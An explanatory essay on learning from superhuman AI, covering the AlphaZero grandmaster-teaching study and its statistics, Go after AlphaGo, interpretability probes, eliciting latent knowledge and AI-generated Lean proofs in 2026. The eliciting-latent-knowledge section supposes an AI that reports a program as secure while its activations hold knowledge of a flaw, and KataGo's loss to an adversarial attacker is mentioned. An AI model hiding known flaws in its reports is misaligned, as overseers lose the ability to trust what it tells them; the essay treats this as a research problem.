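Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. A standard error estimates how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the study. A gain about seven times its standard error would be very strong evidence that the gain was not due to chance.

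The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts makes 0.85. The standard error looks too small. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the gains by the square root of their number:

standard error = s / √13

For this to equal 0.12, s would have to be about 0.43, which would put most of the gains within half a puzzle of the average. But gains come in whole puzzles, and the article says that 3 of them were zero and 2 were negative. The least spread-out set of gains that fits these counts and adds up to the required 11 is two of −1, three of 0, three of +1 and five of +2. Its standard deviation is 1.14, so the standard error must be at least 1.14 / √13, or 0.32.

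Neither the article's main text nor Schut's thesis, which repeats the figure, explains how the team computed the error. One possible cause is a missing square root. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, which is consistent with the counts, but this is only a guess. Outsiders can't check it by recalculating the error, because the team withholds the players' individual answers to protect their privacy.

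With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is 2.7 times its error instead of seven. If teaching had no effect, a t-test would then give a result this large about 2% of the time. That is the most favourable case, and it also treats the 13 concepts as independent, although each player contributed three or four of them. A cruder test counts only the 8 improvements and 2 declines. If both were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

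Much of the gain also comes from the first grandmaster, who accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, even if every answer were independent. The improvement is probably real, since all four players' scores rose, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error suggests. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

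### What else could have raised the scores

Even if the players did improve, they may have improved for some reason other than learning the concepts. The study had no control group and didn't test the players on any concept they hadn't studied, so we can't tell how much they would have improved after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

Phase 2 taught the players that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong, in addition to whatever it taught them about the concepts. Suppose AlphaZero's move is a player's first choice in 25% of the positions and second choice in another 40% (invented numbers). A player who learns only to play their second choice would raise their score from 25% to 40% without learning any concept.

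Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They reply that top players routinely search for moves that aren't obvious, which should make them harder to influence in this way. Schut adds in the thesis that the players are used to working with chess engines, and that learning to look for the kind of move an engine would consider would be useful anyway. The first reply has some force, but the players still missed three quarters of the puzzles in Phase 1, so they had plenty of room to adjust. Even if learning to look for engine-like moves is useful, that doesn't support the claim that the players learned particular concepts that only AlphaZero had.

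The scoring makes the problem worse because it counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a move that was almost as good scored zero, the same as a blunder. AlphaZero's main line after 9.Bg5 ends with White only slightly better, so other sensible moves may be nearly as good. Players could therefore raise their scores by getting better at predicting AlphaZero without getting any better at chess. Schut and colleagues also point out that a human player may choose a move to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, whereas AlphaZero trained to play as well as possible. A strong engine could instead measure how much worse each chosen move is than the best one, which would give credit for good alternatives.

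Marking the players' reasoning guards against lucky guesses, but someone has to judge whether the reasoning is right. A marker who knows an answer comes from Phase 3 might mark it more generously.

The scores could also understate what the players learned. According to Schut, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their Phase 3 comments but then played something else. The thesis calls this overthinking and suggests that the players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives the simpler explanation that choosing between ideas is often harder than finding them. A count of such mentions in Phase 1, before the teaching, would help. If they were just as common then, the Phase 3 mentions are no sign of learning.

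The puzzles also varied in difficulty. Drawing them at random prevents a consistent bias towards easier positions in Phase 3, but each phase had only four positions per concept, so one player could easily have received an easier set by luck.

### Separating a concept from an expectation of strange moves

A better study would teach each player one concept and test them on two. Half the players would study AlphaZero's solutions for concept A and half for concept B, and everyone would take tests on both, before and after. The quantity of interest is then:

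concept effect = gain on the taught concept − gain on the untaught concept

If players gain 22 points on the concept they studied and 20 on the one they didn't, nearly all of the improvement is general, whereas with gains of 22 and 3, most of it is specific to the studied concept. Each position should appear in the first test for half the players and in the second for the other half, so that differences in difficulty between the tests cancel out.

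The test should also include positions where the natural move is best, to check whether players have learned when an idea applies. Players who have only learned to expect an odd move will start to get these positions wrong. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the learning lasts.

Schut made a similar comparison with AI students, training a student network on one discovered concept and then testing it on others. Some of these were linked to the first concept in the graph of related concepts, and some were not. Schut used a second student, trained on random positions, to correct for some concepts being easier to learn in general. The published curves cover two taught concepts, each with five linked and five unlinked ones. The students did significantly better on the linked concepts, so they had learned something more specific than how to play better chess in general. The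 same test can be run on people, without assuming that they would respond in the same way.

The main obstacle is finding enough players. Suppose teaching raises the success rate to 50% on the taught concept and 35% on the untaught one. A study would need about 170 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, compared with 51 in all of Phase 3. If each player answers 12 test positions per condition, that means at least 14 players, and more if each player's answers are correlated. Schut and colleagues restricted the study to the very best players because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. There are far more ordinary grandmasters, but if they failed to learn a concept, it might be because they weren't strong enough.

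### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since about 2017, on a larger scale than any laboratory study could match. Records exist of millions of their moves from before and after they began, although the players don't learn isolated concepts and nobody assigns them to groups.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the gap between the two, the better the human decision. If the chance is 50% after the program's move and 47% after the human move (invented numbers), the gap is three percentage points.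 The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for every move.

According to Scientific American, the quality of professional Go players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to improve after AlphaGo's 2016 and 2017 matches. Players also began to depart from known games earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it created a sequence that had not appeared before in their game records. Novel moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but novelty was associated with better decisions afterwards.

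A comparison of dates can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, because other things may have changed at the same time. Two further studies summarised in *Computers and chess masters* strengthen the case. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, after a total gain of two points. This timing suggests that players improved because they could study with an engine, not just because they had seen AlphaGo's games. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

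The other study used military service in South Korea as a natural experiment. Go players in the army, who had no access to the new engines, didn't improve significantly, while players outside the army did. This comes closer to a control group than anything in the grandmaster study. The comparison is imperfect because life in the army may also leave less time for practice, and the players in the army may still have improved by an amount that wasn't statistically significant.

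Shin and colleagues' measure of quality has the same weakness as the grandmaster study, because both rely on a program to judge which moves are good. If professionals copy moves from one engine and another engine of the same type scores them, their scores will rise partly because the two engines tend to choose the same moves. The problem is less serious in Shin and colleagues' work because modern engines are far stronger than any person, and the measure includes how much worse a move is than the engine's choice, not only whether the two match.

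The evidence of a sudden change is weaker for chess. Chess players had worked with superhuman engines for years before AlphaZero, so a new type of engine would probably affect them less than the first strong engines affected Go players.

### Understanding or memory

Players can make better moves without understanding the game better. Go players, for example, can memorise an engine's opening moves, and a memorised move scores as well as one they could have worked out themselves.

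*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares the moves in 300 years of human Go games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The human moves matched the program's choices more and more often over the centuries, and the match rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The paper proposes that people copy the programs' solutions and then keep passing them on to one another, and it mentions signs of a similar convergence in chess.

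The rise in novelty is consistent with play becoming more similar to the engines'. An engine's opening move is novel the first time a professional plays it, because no earlier game contains it. Hundreds of players can then adopt it. If people were copying the engines, we would expect both a burst of new moves and this growing similarity, so higher novelty is not by itself a sign of human creativity.

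Copying is easiest in openings because the same positions recur, and the change in professional play is also most visible there. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* covers 31,559 games by 1,852 human players from the years since AlphaGo. It describes engines as ubiquitous in serious study and reports a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021.

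Researchers can separate memory from understanding by examining play after a game leaves the sequences players could have prepared. Professionals who have only memorised an engine's moves should fall back towards their old level as soon as an opponent does something unexpected. If they have learned why the moves work, some of the improvement should carry over to unfamiliar positions and to good moves the engine would not have chosen. The final phase of the grandmaster study tested this kind of transfer, since none of its positions had appeared earlier. This gives it an advantage over the much larger Go data, where a rise in average move quality could come from either memory or understanding.

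Memorisation and judgement are hard to separate in practice. A corner sequence that Shin Jinseo had memorised helped him beat KataGo, but he also had to judge that it suited the game.

### Who gains from a teacher that doesn't explain

정 reports that Lee Sedol gave a lecture in July 2026 to mark ten years since his match with AlphaGo. Lee thinks AI has widened the gap between the top players and the rest, because the top players make better use of it.

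A plausible reason is that an engine doesn't explain its moves, but a very strong player can often work out the explanation by trying alternatives and seeing how the estimated winning chances change. A weaker player may be able to do little more than copy the move, which stops helping once the position is slightly different. Schut and colleagues relied on the same ability when they taught by example, and chose world-class players partly because they could recognise patterns without an explanation. Schut reported that the stronger players in this group didn't gain more, but there were only four players, all of similar strength, so this is very weak evidence about the gap Lee described.

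Lee was giving an experienced player's impression, and the figures on Go don't test it directly, because average quality can rise whether the gap widens or narrows. Age could also explain some of what he has seen. Younger professionals gained the most from the engines, so if the top players are younger than the rest, they would have pulled ahead even if they were no better at interpreting an engine's moves than older players of the same strength. Researchers could check this by following the same professionals from before 2017 and comparing how much players of the same age but different initial strength improved.

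## What the findings imply for other superhuman systems

AlphaZero is one of the most closely studied superhuman systems, so people who work on other systems look to it for lessons. They draw quite different ones, partly because there are several situations in which people can't read a system's knowledge directly, and each needs a different method.

### Three senses of unreadable knowledge

Some of a program's knowledge is easy to read. Stockfish 8's programmers wrote the weight of king safety into the code, where anyone can look it up. AlphaZero's visit counts are just as easy to read and show which move it ranks highest.

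Researchers can find other knowledge only if they think to look for it and have labelled examples. For instance, a person can't tell whether a queen can be captured by looking at a layer's 16,384 activations, but a researcher can find this information with a probe trained on thousands of positions labelled with the right answer.

Superhuman systems may also contain knowledge that nobody has thought to test for. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in AlphaZero's later layers, and more probes would have helped only if someone had first guessed what to probe for.

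These categories depend on what people know at the time. For example, linear probes could read the board from Othello-GPT's activations once Neel Nanda changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", although the network itself had not changed.

People can also understand a concept without being able to label examples of it. Any Go player understands what it means for Black to be winning with perfect play, but nobody can tell whether this is true of an ordinary middlegame position, so nobody has the labels to fit a reliable probe for it.

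### Whether self-taught systems converge on human concepts

Researchers had found human concepts in neural networks before AlphaZero. Some units in image classifiers respond to recognisable things, and some language models represent the grammatical structure of sentences. But those networks learned from human-made data, and people chose the classifiers' categories, so the concepts could have come from people. AlphaZero trained without human games, and its training didn't reward it for playing like a person. McGrath and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should now expect to find understandable concepts in a wider range of systems.

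Some AI safety researchers connect this result with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learners will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts if they study the same world. Even an accurate explanation of a superhuman system's decisions might be of little use if people couldn't understand the concepts in it. If the hypothesis is true, such an explanation would mostly use ideas that people already have or could learn.

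The argument that other superhuman systems would also learn human concepts depends on those concepts coming from the task. This is plausible for chess, where the rules make the queen powerful, so any strong player has to notice when it is in danger. But people developed their chess concepts to win at chess, and AlphaZero trained for the same goal under the same rules. A system that learns to predict which patients will return to hospital is less likely to share a doctor's concepts. It might predict well from patterns in billing records that doctors don't consider.

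The probes also test only for human concepts, so they don't measure what share of a network's concepts are human. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network uses 1,000 concepts and researchers find 180 of the 200 human concepts they test for. Those 180 are 90% of the human concepts tested but only 18% of the concepts the network uses. The probes could give the same results for a network that used only those 180. Most probe scores levelled off halfway through AlphaZero's network, so the share of concepts the probes didn't test for may well be large.

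The training runs that ended with opposite replies to the Ruy Lopez are fairly weak evidence against convergence on human concepts, because two players can share every concept and still prefer different openings. Features that appeared in every independent run but that no expert could interpret would be stronger evidence, because the game would then be leading learners to the same concepts, but ones that people don't have.

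### Whether chess is an unusually easy case

In most fields, researchers have to collect examples of a concept before they can test for it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they could build on chess engines, which already contained simple functions for many standard ideas. Stockfish 8 can label 100,000 positions automatically, applying the same definition to each. People in the AI safety community objected early on that the approach would be hard to extend to messier fields, where nobody can write a reliable formula for the concepts that matter.

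In Go, Tomlin and colleagues' probes did much worse with labels from reviewers' comments than with labels taken from the board, probably in part because reviewers leave out what both players can see.

Schut and colleagues also chose chess because people have studied it for so long that its literature and game records give a fairly good estimate of what humans know. Another reason was that Elo ratings measure skill, which makes it easier to check that a concept is useful than it would be in science or medicine.

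The objection depends on good labels staying scarce outside games. That was a safer assumption in 2021, when the AlphaZero preprint appeared, than it is now, because language models can label huge numbers of documents cheaply. But these labels help only with concepts that the labelling model already handles well, and the probe may learn to reproduce the model's mistakes. To overcome the objection, researchers would need to fit probes for a vague concept using such labels, then show that the probes agree with experts and that changing the activations along the probes' directions changes the system's behaviour as expected.

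Even if self-taught systems do converge on human concepts, those concepts could be easier to detect in chess than in other fields. A medical system might contain many of a doctor's concepts, and researchers might still struggle to confirm it.

### Whether researchers can extract knowledge without labels

Schut and colleagues think that most interpretability researchers have tried to force machine knowledge into existing human concepts, with limited success. Their method compares a line chosen by AlphaZero's search with one it rejected. Nobody has to label the concept, so the method has no obvious reason to stop working when the system becomes better than the people studying it. A method that relies on expert labels can fail at that point, because the experts no longer know the right answers.

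For this reason, the study interested people who work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when its overseers can't check the answer themselves. Suppose a system writes a long program and reports that the program is secure, while the system's activations contain information about a flaw that no reviewer would notice. The overseers would like to get that information without relying on the report.

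In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried a related approach on language models. They compared activations for pairs of contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the same question, and without using any labels found directions that correlated with the truth. Burns has argued that such methods should continue to work on superhuman systems.

The chess study supports this hope less than it might seem to. Overseers usually have a specific question, such as whether a program is secure, and lack only the answer, whereas Schut and colleagues' method produces an unlabeled vector that someone then has to interpret. In chess, researchers also have an independent check, because they can play out AlphaZero's line and see who wins. A direction that seems to separate true statements from false ones might instead track what people believe, and researchers can't detect the difference when they are mistaken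 themselves.

The implications for other systems depend on the vectors representing real units of knowledge, and there is still little evidence that they do. If players improved just as much on concepts they had not studied, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Schut and colleagues suggest that their methods could form a framework for other systems, but they did not test them on any.

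### Whether the skill comes mostly from search

A system can be superhuman without any hidden knowledge. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied largely on chess knowledge that experts had programmed into it. It won because it could examine far more continuations than a person could. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one possible source of superhuman skill.

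AlphaGo Zero's ratings suggest that computing power is important, since search added more than 2,000 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, although the formula is unreliable over such a wide gap.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador makes a similar argument about mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao expected such a problem to require either new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that nobody has yet found a new kind of mathematics in the proof,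 and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search.

This explanation works only if the parts that the search combines are simple or familiar. That was true of Deep Blue, but AlphaZero's search relies on the evaluations of a network whose more than 20 million weights were learned in training, not written by people. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, so it can't have won by searching more positions. Self-play also trains the policy head to predict the search's choices, so the network can later learn an idea that the search found early in training.

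A direct test would be to replace AlphaZero's value head with a formula made only of human concepts, like the one McGrath and colleagues fitted to its output, and leave the search unchanged. If the program stayed about as strong, we would have little reason to think the value head held important hidden knowledge. A large drop in strength would be harder to interpret, because the formula might contain the right concepts but combine them too crudely.

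### How far games resemble language models

AlphaZero was easier to study than an ordinary language model partly because chess has exact rules. Researchers can move one piece and work out which facts about the position have changed. Changing one word in a paragraph can alter its tone, its meaning and what the reader infers about the writer, and no program can list all the effects.

The fixed board also helps, because each activation in AlphaZero's network corresponds to a square, so researchers could display the patterns they found on a chessboard. Text has no similar map, since the tenth word of one document has no particular relation to the tenth word of another.

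Language models learn from human writing, so they are more likely than AlphaZero to contain human concepts, but finding one there is much weaker evidence that independent learners converge on the same concepts. Unlike AlphaZero, language models can explain their answers in words, but an explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

The basic tools carry over to other systems. Schut and colleagues note that linear probes and similar methods have recovered complex concepts from networks in many fields. The findings are less safe to generalize, because some of them weaken even within board games. Probes and chess networks both did worse in Chess960. The Go-playing language model that Chen and colleagues tested could not reliably apply the beginner's concept of atari, and often identified one where there was none, even though Go has a fixed board and exact rules.

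Language models can also work under conditions more like those of a game. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had them write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Their best system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler system that only alternated between generating a proof and checking it solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

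That simpler system gives some support to the view that much of the skill comes from search, since it achieved a lot by repeatedly making attempts and checking them. But a large language model, itself a complex system, generated those attempts. The study also shows only that the language model can benefit from exact rules and a checkable outcome, not that researchers can interpret its activations any better than before.

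### Mathematics in 2026: proofs that people can check but not yet understand

A computer can check a formal proof without understanding it. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) describes David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof as a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ". For example, if line 1 is "A" and line 2 is "if A then B", line 3 can be "B". The computer can check this step by comparing symbols.

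Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separately written programs had then checked the proof. Experts needed to understand only the statement, which they had vetted carefully, and not the code.

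These extra checks are necessary because code that compiles may prove something other than what its author says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for non-specialists, warns readers to run several tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests systematically on many of them.

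Alpöge published no readable version of the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

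Two months earlier, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this kind of progress in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage this process.

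People similarly inferred that move 37 had a teachable idea behind it, because a human professional who wins with a shocking move usually has one and can teach it to others. AlphaGo's win showed that its play was strong, but the move came without an explanation. In both cases, a result that would be good evidence of a teachable idea from a human was weaker evidence from a machine.

Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about how much is lost. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean code doesn't qualify. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority, because he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied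 the proof.

Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, replies in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematicians have always differed on this. Some want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. Gowers didn't want to tell the first group that their temperament was wrong.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two further replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. For instance, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without also becoming good at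 explaining them.

Events have partly confirmed Doğan's view. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical exception to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist. Number theorists had tried to prove this for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that within weeks, mathematicians had posted a series of simpler proofs, one of them only three pages long. Several of the mathematicians had used AI models to find the simplifications. Bryce Kerr, who wrote one of the new proofs, asks an AI to explain the main ideas, fills in the details alone, and goes back with questions when stuck.

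The Riemann proof is much longer, but readers have started on it too. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into 14 components. According to the guide, the difficulty lies in one estimate about prime numbers, and the steps from there to the theorem are fairly well understood. This outline is far from an understanding of the proof, but mathematicians can use it to see where to look for the new ideas.

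AlphaZero's activations have no defined meaning until someone finds one, whereas every line of a Lean proof has an exact meaning and is hard to read only because there are 17 million of them. The Riemann proof is closer to Deep Blue's search, in which a person could have followed any single line of play but not all of them together. The rapid simplification of the Landau–Siegel proof is therefore encouraging for mathematics, but it is little help in predicting how soon anyone will be able to read a network.

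The check is also much stronger in mathematics than in games. A proof verified in Lean covers every case of the theorem, and mathematicians can rely on it without trusting Claude. A game program's record covers only the positions it has met. KataGo, for example, lost whole rings of stones to an attacker that amateurs could beat. Many other uses of AI have an even weaker check than Go. If a superhuman medical system recommended a treatment that no doctor would have chosen, the hospital couldn't verify it in Lean or test it in a thousand practice games. The doctors would have a much stronger reason than a chess player or a mathematician to find out what the recommendation was based on.
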